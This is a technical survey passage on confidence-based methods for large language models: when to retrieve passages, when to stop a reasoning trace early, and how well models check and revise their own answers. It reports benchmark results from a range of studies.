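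How much retrieval harms a model's answers depends on the search engine as well as the model. Passages from Wikipedia turned 13.2% of Qwen3-8B's TriviaQA answers from right to wrong, while passages from the pools did so for only 3.7% on the same questions. The harm also seems to depend on how much the model already knows. With the same Wikipedia index, retrieval corrected fewer TriviaQA answers for the 32B model than for the 8B model and made more of them wrong. If this pattern continues in stronger models, a search engine that helps a weak model could make a strong one worse.

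The size of the benefit from avoiding harm is less certain for the larger model, Qwen3-32B. On Natural Questions, its advantage fell from 3.5 points to 0.6 under exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it is identical to the reference answer apart from details such as capitals and punctuation. Qwen3-32B writes longer responses when it has passages to read, and these are marked wrong under exact match. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the advantage was about 5 points on every measure.

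### The cost of answering first

To measure closed-book confidence, the system has to generate a closed-book answer to every question, even when it then searches. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA with Wikipedia, this first answer took 107 milliseconds on average. Searching and answering with one passage took 132 milliseconds, only 25 more, because most of the time goes into generating tokens rather than processing the prompt.

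If the rule skips the search for a share s of questions, its average time is 107 + (1 − s) × 132 milliseconds. This is faster than always searching, which took 132 milliseconds, only if the rule skips the search for more than 81% of questions (107/132). If each search reads five passages, always searching took 201 milliseconds, and the rule is faster only if it skips more than 53% (107/201).

When Dong and colleagues gave the simple policies the same average time instead of the same number of passages, the adaptive rule's 7.5-point advantage on the TriviaQA pools became a 6.1-point deficit. The rule stayed ahead in three of the four Wikipedia settings, where it skipped most searches. These times assume a fast local index that returns a passage in 18 milliseconds. Each skipped search would save more time with a slower search service, so a developer would have to repeat the calculation with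 their own search times.

### Stated confidence as the trigger

In *Beyond Self-Knowledge*, Sah, Zhang and Lian (2026) tested three hosted models without usable token probabilities. The access service listed them as GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model was asked for a provisional answer and a confidence between 0 and 1. If the confidence was below a threshold, the system retrieved up to five passages and asked the model again. Otherwise it returned the provisional answer. The best thresholds on separate validation questions were 1.0 for GPT and Gemini and 0.9 for Claude.

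Across 3,000 questions from six sets, the average F1 was 0.401 without retrieval, 0.467 with retrieval every time and 0.483 with the confidence rule. The rule used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but 28% more tokens, because it made an extra call.

Sah and colleagues then tested whether the rule had chosen the right questions. For each model and question set, they retrieved for the same number of questions but picked them arbitrarily. The confidence rule scored higher in 17 of 18 cases, by 0.024 on average.

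Some of that advantage must come from something other than selecting which questions to retrieve for. On 2WikiMultihopQA with GPT-5.5, the rule retrieved for every question, as the always-retrieve policy did, but scored 0.015 higher. The difference may come from random variation between runs or from the extra step of writing a provisional answer. The comparison group reused answers from the two fixed policies and skipped that step, a limitation that Sah and colleagues acknowledge. A fairer test would run the same two-step process with retrieval assigned at random.

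Low stated confidence modestly predicted which questions would benefit from retrieval (AUROC 0.628), which is better evidence that the signal carries some information. But the rule was statistically significantly better than always retrieving in only two of the 18 cases, and significantly worse in one, Gemini on Natural Questions.

Skipping retrieval can lower accuracy when a model is confidently wrong, as it did with Gemini. With a threshold of 1.0, the system skipped retrieval only when Gemini stated complete confidence, which it did on more than half of these questions. The confidence rule scored 0.368, compared with 0.415 for always retrieving. The threshold was already at its maximum, so the only stricter option was to retrieve for every question.

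### Counting names in the training text

Confidence-based triggers miss confident errors. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a model invented the name of a film's director. DRAGIN's uncertainty score was low for the false name and high for "II", a token copied from the question. QuCo-RAG ignores the model's probabilities and instead counts how often names appear in the model's training text.

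The method makes two checks. Before the model writes anything, a program finds the names in the question and looks up how often each appears in the training text. If the average count is below 1,000, the program searches with the question as the query. After each sentence, a small model extracts the claims as triples of a subject, a relation and an object. If the subject and object of any claim never appear within the same 1,000-token stretch of the training text, the program searches for the subject and relation. The query leaves out the doubtful object, much as FLARE leaves out doubtful words. The main model then rewrites the sentence.

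Min and colleagues used the OLMo 2 models, whose training text of about 4 trillion tokens is public. A specialised index returns each count within milliseconds. On 2WikiMultihopQA, the 7-billion-parameter model got 20.1% of answers exactly right without searching, 23.7% with one search per question, 25.3% with SeaKR and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG.

The counts seem useful for selecting which questions to search for. With only the first check, QuCo-RAG searched 0.76 times per question and scored 27.6%. Searching for a random 76% of questions would be expected to score about 22.8%, by the calculation Dong and colleagues use. It is harder to say how much of the remaining gain comes from the second check's trigger, because that check also adds new queries and raises the number of searches to 2.61 per question.

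The advantage was clearest for rare names. When the names in a question appeared at most ten times in the training text, QuCo-RAG scored 10 to 17 points higher than the model without retrieval. FLARE and DRAGIN did search, but they scored almost the same as the model without retrieval. They may have searched at the wrong words, as in the film director example.

Most developers do not publish their training text, so Min and colleagues also tried using counts from OLMo 2's training text for other models. With GPT-5-chat, QuCo-RAG scored 59.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA, compared with 51.0% for one search per question. This suggests that the training texts of different models overlap enough for one to substitute for another, at least for facts found in Wikipedia.

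A count of zero can be a false alarm. The training text may use another name for the same thing, such as "NYC" for "New York City", or may predate the event in question. Min and colleagues accept these errors because they consider an unnecessary search less harmful than a false statement. That holds if the only harm is extra computation, but the results for Qwen3-32B show that an unnecessary search can also replace a right answer with a wrong one.

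A count above zero doesn't show that a claim is true. "The capital of Australia is Sydney" would pass the second check because "Australia" and "Sydney" often appear together. Popular misconceptions would usually pass for the same reason. QuCo-RAG is therefore much better suited to catching invented links between rarely mentioned people, places and works than false claims that connect two familiar names.

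## Ending the reasoning early

While confidence-based search adds a step when the model seems unsure, early exit ends the reasoning trace once the model seems ready to answer. This can save the operator money, because traces often run to thousands of tokens and the operator pays for each token.

In an example from *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) asked Qwen3-32B how old Allen will be in ten years if Darrell's and Allen's ages are now in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162. Allen is 99 now, so the answer is 109. The model reasoned for 1,060 tokens. They cut this reasoning at seven points and made the model answer immediately each time.

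| Reasoning tokens | 0 | 128 | 256 | 384 | 512 | 768 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 99 | 99 | 112 | 119 | 109 | 109 | 109 |

Stopping at 512 tokens would have halved the trace and kept the right answer. Stopping at 128 would have returned Allen's current age.

### How early the answer settles

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, asked a model for its answer after every sentence of its reasoning trace. Averaged over four kinds of task, Qwen3-4B's answer changed on only 32% of questions, and the model wrote another 760 tokens after the last change. The 760-token figure seems to leave out changes that the model reversed within a few sentences. Including them lowers the average to about 550.

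The averages also hide large differences between tasks. When Qwen3-4B had to choose a tool, its answer never changed on 98% of questions. This was true of only 19% of maths problems with numerical answers, so the reasoning usually did affect the answer there.

*Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) examines when answers become correct, since a settled answer can still be wrong. It tested a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model could answer about 75% of questions correctly if stopped early at some point, and for 37% that point came in the first half of the trace. It got a few questions right only when stopped early. Of the MATH-500 problems that the model eventually got right, it could already answer 61% correctly after a fifth of its reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test,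 the figure was 35%.

Yang and colleagues suggest that models overthink because they were not trained to adjust the length of their reasoning. The results show how much reasoning a perfect stopping rule could cut, but a practical rule has to work without access to the correct answer or the rest of the trace.

### The stopping algorithm

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, describe a loop that covers most of the methods:

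1. The model reasons until it reaches a checkpoint, such as the word "Wait", a paragraph break or a fixed number of tokens.
2. A program estimates whether the reasoning so far is enough to answer the question.
3. A stopping rule compares the estimate with a threshold.
4. If the estimate falls short, the program discards any text it added for the check, and the model resumes from the checkpoint.
5. Otherwise, the program inserts the marker that normally ends the model's thinking, and the model writes its final answer.

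DeepConf discards low-confidence traces and votes among the rest, whereas early exit answers from its single trace. The methods differ mainly in how they make the estimate in step 2.

### Trial answers

DEER, the method that Yang and colleagues introduced, uses words such as "Wait" as checkpoints because they often mark a change of approach. At each one, the program replaces the word with a prompt for the final answer. If the trial answer has n tokens, its confidence is

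C = (1/n) Σ (highest token probability at each position)

Suppose the model writes "109" as three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.70. Then C is 0.89, and with a threshold of 0.95 the model would go back to reasoning.

On four distilled models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, DEER shortened the output by 31% to 43% on average and raised accuracy by 1.7 to 5.7 percentage points. Some of the tests were small, so the 14-billion-parameter model's 10-point gain on AIME 2024 amounts to three more problems solved. The 2026 version of *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* reports that the method shortened the output by 19% to 80% on 11 models, with accuracy still slightly higher than with full reasoning.

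Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3 models were overconfident in their trial answers, so DEER stops these models only if they also end their own thinking after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) tested the two conditions separately on MATH-500 and found that stopping when the model ended its own thinking gave higher accuracy than stopping when confidence was high.

A program can also end the reasoning when successive trial answers agree, instead of using the probability. *Efficiently Scaling LLM Reasoning with Certaindex* (2024) introduced Dynasor, a system that gives more computation to uncertain questions and ends the others early. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how Dynasor handles a single trace. Every 32, 64 or 128 tokens, it inserts the start of a sentence in which the model suddenly realises the answer, and the model completes the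 sentence. Dynasor ends the reasoning once several trial answers in a row agree. Another method, answer convergence, also stops when consecutive answers match.

Stopping when trial answers agree doesn't require token probabilities, but the model can repeat an early mistake. In the problem about Allen's age, the first two trial answers were both 99, so a rule requiring two matching answers would have stopped at the wrong answer. A rule requiring three would have stopped at the right one, but only after 1,024 of the 1,060 tokens.

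### Entropy and hidden states

Trial answers use tokens, and they can be long for tasks such as programming. *Entropy After ‹/Think›* (2025) introduces EAT, a method that avoids them. At each checkpoint, the program temporarily adds the marker that ends the thinking and computes the entropy of the model's next token. It stops the reasoning when the variance of recent entropy values is low. For example, it would let the model continue after entropies of 1.2, 0.4 and 0.9, but stop it after a run of values close to 0.1.

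EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on MATH-500 and AIME 2025 without lowering accuracy. The entropy can also come from a different model that reads the same trace, so a local model with 4 billion parameters could be used to determine when to stop Claude 3.7, whose logits were not available.

A probe can make the estimate from a hidden state that the model has already computed. Datta and colleagues trained one to predict, at the end of each sentence, whether the current answer would match the final one. The reasoning stops when the probe's score exceeds a threshold. On Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by less than 2%. A single probe trained on all four kinds of task did about as well as separate ones. Since the probe predicts only whether the answer will change, it can stop the reasoning at a wrong answer that the model would have kept anyway.

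In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained probes on 1,500 competition problems. After only four reasoning tokens, the probes could predict whether the model's answer would be right, with an AUROC of 0.84. Part of this performance comes from recognising hard problems, since the AUROC was only 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones. The probes may also have partly predicted whether the model would finish in time, because David limited each output to 512 tokens, while Qwen3-8B averaged over 4,000 on similar problems in the tests by Dong and colleagues. Even an accurate prediction that a model will eventually succeed is not enough for a program to decide when to stop the reasoning.

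Tan and colleagues tried using several stopping signals to decide, before a model began reasoning, whether it should reason at all. A 7-billion-parameter distilled model got 47.5% of GPQA-Diamond right with full reasoning. With Dynasor's rule, the model skipped reasoning on 53% of questions, and its accuracy fell to 31.3%. DEER's rule kept accuracy at 47.0%, but the model skipped reasoning on only 4% of questions.

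### How confidence changes over time

DEER never stops a trace if its confidence stays low, and these traces can be the longest. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* that traces ending in a wrong answer averaged more than 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for those ending in a right one. Confidence also tended to rise late in the wrong traces, so it distinguished right from wrong traces better near the start.

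Their method, CoDE-Stop, computes the confidence cₖ of a trial answer at each checkpoint k and stops for either of two reasons. The first is that cₖ reaches a threshold that rises over the first few checkpoints. In the best setting it started at 0.9 and stopped rising after two checkpoints, so for most of a trace it is a fixed threshold like DEER's. The second is that the trace has shown too many signs of trouble, which the program adds up as

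Dₖ = Σ wᵢvᵢ, for i from 1 to k

vᵢ = 1 if 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ < 0.55, and 0 otherwise

wᵢ = log(Tₖ / Tᵢ) + 1

where Tᵢ is the number of tokens up to checkpoint i. The quantity 2cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁ is the current confidence plus its latest change. If confidence falls from 0.80 to 0.65, it is 0.50, and the checkpoint counts against the trace. If confidence rises from 0.50 to 0.65, it is 0.80, and the checkpoint doesn't count. The weight makes early trouble matter more. With natural logarithms, a bad checkpoint at token 1,000 has a weight of 3.3 by the time the trace reaches 10,000 tokens, while one at token 10,000 has a weight of 1.

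CoDE-Stop used 25% to 50% fewer tokens than full reasoning, and Hosseini and colleagues report a better balance of accuracy and compute than with DEER or EAT. Much of the benefit comes from cutting off long traces. Adding a limit of 40 checkpoints to DEER also reduced the tokens used on wrong answers, but by less. When Hosseini and colleagues rescaled the weights so that scores no longer built up with trace length, the savings almost disappeared.

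### Stopping within an error limit

Dong and colleagues let the operator directly limit how many right answers early exit loses, which an operator cannot work out from a threshold of 0.95. They count a question as lost if full reasoning would have answered it correctly but the early answer is wrong, and they look for the rule that uses the least computation while losing at most a share α of all questions.

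The rule is tested on calibration questions with known answers, using a procedure called Learn-then-Test. If the rule loses k of n questions, the program computes

p = Pr[Bin(n, α) ≤ k]

which is the probability of losing so few if the true loss rate were α. The rule passes if p is at most 0.05. Suppose α is 5% and there are 99 calibration questions. A rule that loses one passes, with p = 0.039. A rule that loses two fails, with p = 0.12, although two in 99 is only 2%. With so few questions, a rule that truly loses 5% could easily lose just two by luck. The program tests thresholds from the most cautious to the most aggressive and stops at the first failure, so that trying many thresholds does not let a bad one through by chance.

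With at least 95% confidence, the chosen rule loses no more than 5% of future questions. This guarantee holds on average, not for any particular question, and doesn't cover questions the model would have got wrong anyway. It also assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions. *Online Reasoning Calibration* (2026) applies the same test to a probe that keeps updating while the model reasons, and needs a similar assumption.

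Dong and colleagues broke that assumption by calibrating rules on one task and using them on another. The loss exceeded the 5% limit in 18 of 44 pairs of tasks. Recalibrating on the new task brought the loss back under the limit every time.

*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the share of questions on which the model stops because it is confident but gives a wrong answer, whether or not more reasoning would have helped. It adds a margin to the error rate measured on the calibration questions, and uses a larger margin when there are fewer of them. The model also gives up if its confidence falls below a second threshold, which rises as the trace gets longer. Giving up saves the most reasoning when many questions are too hard for the model.

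*Conformal Thinking*'s guarantee also requires the risk to change in only one direction as the threshold rises, which a small sample can't confirm. The error stayed within the limit even when Wang and colleagues calibrated on mathematics and tested on science, or the reverse. That is only one pair of datasets, so the 44 pairs are better evidence of how often changing the task causes problems. Moving from short traces to long ones, however, caused problems for the second threshold.

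Holding every method to the same limit also allows a fair comparison with the simplest alternative, cutting every trace at the same length. Dong and colleagues tried 15 combinations of model and task. At a 5% limit, a fixed length saved 20.5% of tokens on average. A learned rule that combined eight features, including confidence and the number of matching answers, saved 22.7%. The learned rule's savings were 10 to 17 percentage points higher than the fixed length's on free-form mathematics with Qwen3 models, but 4 to 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test.

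Rules based on one signal usually saved less than stopping at a fixed length. This was true in 13 of the 15 combinations for a policy that could choose among confidence, entropy, agreement and sudden jumps in confidence, and in 14 for agreement alone. If a signal sometimes indicates high confidence in a wrong answer, the threshold must be very cautious to stay within 5%, so the rule rarely stops the reasoning early.

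These savings also assume that the server keeps the trace in memory between trial answers. With the trace resent each time at a quarter of the price of generated tokens, stopping at a fixed length was cheaper in every combination than using the learned rule with its 14 checkpoints.

### The November 2026 audit

The original studies used different models and measured compute in different ways. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues compared ten methods on the same five models and eight tests. The models were Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, R1-Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Five tests covered mathematics and science, one covered programming, and two (TruthfulQA and HaluEval) covered factual accuracy.

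The model generated one complete trace for each question. Nguyen and colleagues then ran every method on this same trace, giving each only the text up to the current checkpoint, so differences between methods did not come from chance differences between traces. For each method, they counted all the tokens it caused the model to generate, including trial answers.

They also computed results for a hindsight oracle, which tries several fixed lengths of reasoning and uses the correct answer to pick the shortest one that produces it. The table gives the accuracy of each policy for two of the models.

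| Policy | What it checks | gpt-oss-20b, maths and science | gpt-oss-20b, factuality | Qwen3.5-4B, maths and science | Qwen3.5-4B, factuality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | – | 0.381 | 0.536 | 0.469 | 0.524 |
| Full reasoning | – | 0.824 | 0.611 | 0.802 | 0.569 |
| Hindsight oracle | The right answer | 0.894 | 0.703 | 0.865 | 0.683 |
| Statistical Early Exit | Uncertainty in the trace | 0.824 | 0.609 | 0.802 | 0.573 |
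| EntroCut | Entropy | 0.773 | 0.595 | 0.700 | 0.459 |
| DEER | Confidence in a trial answer | 0.773 | 0.594 | 0.686 | 0.465 |
| DTSR-1 | The model's view of whether it has reasoned enough | 0.704 | 0.600 | 0.529 | 0.490 |
| CoDE-Stop | Confidence over time | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.532 | 0.455 |
| Dynasor | Matching trial answers | 0.709 | 0.610 | 0.519 | 0.510 |
| Answer convergence | Matching trial answers | 0.741 | 0.609 | 0.656 | 0.533 |
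| PUMA | Redundant steps and trial answers | 0.799 | 0.605 | 0.651 | 0.517 |
| TERMINATOR | Hidden states | 0.450 | 0.549 | 0.572 | 0.531 |
| Thought Calibration | Hidden states | 0.661 | 0.602 | 0.308 | 0.492 |

On mathematics and science, only Statistical Early Exit kept the accuracy of full reasoning for these two models, because it hardly ever stopped early. DEER lost 5 percentage points on gpt-oss-20b and nearly 12 on Qwen3.5-4B, though the original experiments found small gains. CoDE-Stop lost more than 20 points on both models. Nguyen and colleagues used default settings for methods that need no training, while Hosseini and colleagues had adjusted one of CoDE-Stop's thresholds to the typical trace length of each test. The difference in results suggests that these methods need retuning for each new model and task. For most of them, the most common failure was stopping before the model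 had reached a reliable answer.

Nguyen and colleagues combine accuracy and token use into one score by multiplying two fractions. The first is the share of the accuracy gap between no reasoning and the oracle that a method closes. The second is the oracle's token count divided by the method's, capped at 1. On gpt-oss-20b, DEER closed about 76% of the gap in mathematics and science but used roughly twice as many tokens as the oracle, so it scored 0.381. Statistical Early Exit was more accurate but scored only 0.191. The best scores for the five models ranged from 0.207 to 0.406. In programming, no method scored above 0.15 on any model except Gemma. The first 20 tokens of a program are usually imports and a function name, so confidence in them is little evidence that the program works. Nguyen and colleagues therefore allowed longer trial answers for programming, which used more tokens.

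Early exit did worst on the factuality tests. With DEER, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.465, below the 0.524 it scored without reasoning. Six other methods also scored below 0.524. But DEER raised R1-Qwen3-8B's score from 0.540 to 0.565.

The oracle's score is an inflated estimate of how well a stopping rule could do, especially on factuality, because a question counts as right if any of several attempts succeeds. HaluEval's questions have two possible answers, so random guessing would get at least one of five attempts right 97% of the time. Full reasoning is the safer baseline, and most of the methods did worse than it.

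### Costs that accuracy figures hide

A model that keeps reasoning to become more certain can replace a right answer with a wrong one. For each correct early answer, Nguyen and colleagues measured the share of answers from later stopping points on the same trace that were wrong. For gpt-oss-20b, this share was 0.8% on AIME 2026 and 13.3% on GPQA-Diamond. For R1-Qwen3-8B, it was 1.6% on MATH-500 and 20.6% on HaluEval.

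Some of these reversals happen by chance, because the model samples each answer. To measure the rest, Nguyen and colleagues chose stopping points at random, sampled eight answers at each, and compared the results with the best-fitting curve on which accuracy never falls. The average drop from an earlier point to a later one was 1.2 percentage points larger than chance would explain, and 3.6 points larger for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA. The effect is small on average, but it means that a program searching for the shortest sufficient trace cannot safely assume that every answer after the first right one is also right.

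The second drawback is that the model can keep reasoning in its final answer. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, counted how often a model wrote a second end-of-thinking marker after a program had inserted the first. There was usually more reasoning between the two markers. The table gives the average over five tests.

| Model | With DEER | With Dynasor |
|---|---|---|
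| R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3% | 2.8% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 16.3% | 28.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 33.9% | 22.8% |

With R1-Distill-14B on MATH-500, this never happened when the model ended its thinking by itself, but it happened in about 40% of cases when early exit removed more than 90% of the trace. The affected answers were usually at least twice as long as the others, which cancels part of the saving.

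Koh and colleagues suspected that the model attended too little to the inserted marker, so they added a constant to the marker's attention scores while the model wrote the answer. R1-Distill-14B had continued reasoning on 99 MATH-500 problems. With the added constant, it did so on only 19% of them, and the average answer shrank from 1,678 tokens to 777. But accuracy on those problems fell from 91.9% to 79.8%, so some of the leaked reasoning had been useful. Accuracy rose slightly on the other 401 problems, so overall accuracy stayed at about 87%.

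Nguyen and colleagues also found large differences between models. Qwen3.5-4B showed signs of continued reasoning in nearly half of its earliest exits, while gpt-oss-20b showed them in almost none. The researchers counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" as signs, so some ordinary answers may have been misclassified as continued reasoning. Interrupted reasoning might help explain why Qwen3.5-4B did worse on factual questions with early exit than with no reasoning, but the audit did not test that.

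The third drawback is that the shortened reasoning supports right answers less well. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-4.1-Flash, score how well the remaining trace justified the final answer, on a scale from 10 to 100. Right answers from gpt-oss-20b on GPQA-Diamond averaged 85.2 with full reasoning and 66.3 with DEER. On TruthfulQA, the score for right answers fell by at least 9.8 points with all four methods they examined, on every model, and by 73 points for Qwen3.5-4B with TERMINATOR.

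Users who only need the answer lose nothing from this, but those who read the trace to decide whether to trust the answer have less to check and cannot easily tell a sound conclusion from a lucky guess. The judge is a language model that had only the written trace, so its scores measure how well the text supports the answer, not how the answering model reached it.

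## Checking and revising one's own answer

A self-correction loop spends extra computation on a finished answer, whereas early exit saves computation by accepting the model's current answer. In the loop, the model writes an answer, judges it, and revises it if the judgment is unfavourable. This judgment is the confidence signal, and it can be a yes or no, a probability such as P(True), or a written critique.

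When a model checks its own answer, it can accept a wrong answer (a false acceptance) or reject a right one, and may then make the right answer wrong by revising it.

### Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and rewrite it, with a separate prompt for each step:

fbₜ = M(x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(x, y₀, fb₀, …, yₜ, fbₜ)

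Here x is the task, yₜ is a draft, fbₜ is the feedback on that draft, and M is the model. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the feedback contains a signal to stop. If the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, the feedback might suggest the formula n(n + 1)/2, and the next draft would use it.

GPT-4's revised dialogue responses won 74.6% of comparisons with its first drafts, and revision raised the share of programs it sped up from 27.3% to 36.0%. On grade-school maths, accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The models struggled to judge whether their maths answers were right, and ChatGPT's feedback on its own solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, revision raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, so the models could correct some mistakes that they had failed to find.

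*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) replaced the general critique with specific questions. Suppose a model is asked to list politicians born in New York, and its draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model turns each claim in the draft into a question, such as where Clinton was born, then answers the questions and revises the list to match. Clinton was born in Chicago, so the model should remove her. The method works better when the model answers the questions without seeing its draft, because models tend to repeat false statements in their context.

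Dhuliawala and colleagues tried this on 56 such questions with Llama 65B. The average list had fewer wrong names (0.68, down from 2.95) but also fewer right ones (0.38, down from 0.59). The share of listed names that were right rose from 17% to 36%, or to only 29% if the model could see its draft while checking. On another set of questions with several short answers each, the model also found more right answers with this method. The method used no outside source in these tests, and *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without one, the check may confirm a wrong answer.

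### Revision without outside feedback

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced several reported gains from self-correction to the use of an answer key. In those experiments, a program compared each answer with the correct one and let the model revise only the wrong ones, so revision could never make a right answer wrong. Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without the key, for up to two rounds, on question sets including CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

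| Model | Questions | First answer | Revised without the key | Revised with the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The results with the answer key show very little about self-correction. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so two random guesses among the remaining options would have raised GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 88%.

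Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on about three-quarters of the maths problems, and it changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Huang and colleagues suspect that asking a model to review its answer pushes it towards another option, especially on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options are often plausible. One round of revision lowered Llama 2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 43.5% with one prompt and to 58.0% with another. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 2 and GPT-4 Turbo, and none raised accuracy.

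Huang and colleagues also found that some of the gains from revision came from a poor first prompt. One task in the Self-Refine study was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and the feedback prompt explained this task more fully than the first prompt did. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, ChatGPT's drafts covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revision lowered this to 75.1%. Revision should also be compared with other uses of the same computation. One round takes three model calls, and with the same number of calls, a vote among three answers raised the accuracy of an earlier version of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K from 76.7% to 82.5%.

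These models date from 2023, and newer ones do more checking before they give an answer. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from models in the DeepSeek R1 family, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The phrases alone do not show that a check had any effect. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most such passages had little effect on the final answer.

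Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence that models can correct themselves partway through. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, they planted errors in models' reasoning and let the models continue. A range of open-weight models corrected the errors within the same response, even models without special training for long reasoning. But a planted error is probably easier to notice than a natural one, because the model would have been unlikely to write it.

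### Why a second look can add information

A model's judgement of its own answer may not add any new information. If the model chose the answer by greedy decoding and then judged it only by token probabilities, it would favour the same answer again. A low probability could still indicate that the answer was doubtful, but it could not identify a better one.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran and colleagues compare producing an answer and then checking it to recall and recognition in human memory. A person who cannot recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. Similarly, a model checking its answer can process the question and the completed answer together, which it could not do while producing the answer.

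They tested this in three steps. Gemma 3 27B first answered thousands of trivia questions without writing any reasoning. It then saw each question with its own answer and replied Y or N to whether the answer was correct. Finally, it saw its verdict and gave a second answer. The model passed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. For every 1,000 questions, that works out as follows:

| First answer | Passed | Rejected |
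|---|---|---|
| Right (755) | 740 | 15 |
| Wrong (245) | 167 | 78 |

A rejection was good evidence of an error, since about 84% of the rejected answers were wrong. A pass was much weaker evidence that an answer was right, because about 82% of the passed answers were right, compared with 75.5% of all answers.

Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after revision. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of the wrong answers it had accepted, and about a third of these changes produced a right answer. Revision therefore corrected roughly 39 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. The net gain was 37 per 1,000, so the model must have changed very few right answers to wrong ones.

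Some of this gain may come from writing more rather than from checking. The model was told not to reason in its first answer, but its second answer often included reasoning. A useful control would be to ask the question again, allowing reasoning but leaving out the verdict.

The evidence that the verdict uses separate information is stronger. Among the wrong answers, the answer's log-probability did not predict which ones the model would reject (AUROC 0.481), but the model's stated confidence did (0.737). A probe of the hidden state at the line break just after the answer predicted rejection better still (0.892). The model stores the assessment behind its stated confidence there, before it reaches the request to check.

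Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma uses this state. They replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which left Gemma almost unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only this state from an otherwise normal run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information.

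It is easier to predict whether a model will find an error than whether it will fix it. Once Gemma had changed a wrong answer, neither its stated confidence nor the strength of its verdict predicted whether the new answer would be right. The probe predicted this modestly for Gemma (AUROC 0.614) and better for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774). Using such a probe to choose which answers to revise would probably avoid some of Gemma's pointless revisions, but not most of them.

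Gemma was also better at rejecting plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o than at rejecting its own. This may be because Gemma could correctly answer most of the questions for which GPT-4o wrote a false answer, whereas its own errors were all on questions it had failed to answer correctly. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily show that Gemma is biased towards its own answers.

### When the check repeats the mistake

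When a model checks an answer to a question about an image, having the answer may not help it much. To verify that a scan shows fluid in the left lung, the model has to look for the fluid again, and it may misread the image in the same way. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Verification Mirage*, using six open-weight models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters and five sets of questions about medical images. Each model answered the questions and then judged its own answers in a fresh context.

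The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. They also rejected many right ones, and 48.5% of their verdicts were wrong. Gemma did far better on trivia, where it accepted a similar share of wrong answers but also nearly every right one.

Jin and colleagues tested whether models accept their own errors more readily than other models' errors. Each of the six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told who had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that all six judges were more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. If a judge accepts half of another model's errors, it would accept 70% of comparable errors of its own at an odds ratio of 2.32, and 90% at 8.53.

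The most likely explanation is that the model makes the same mistake twice. When Jin and colleagues hid a model's wrong answer from it and had it solve the problem again, the new answer matched or was compatible with the old error 79.0% of the time. So hiding the draft, which helped Chain-of-Verification, is not enough here.

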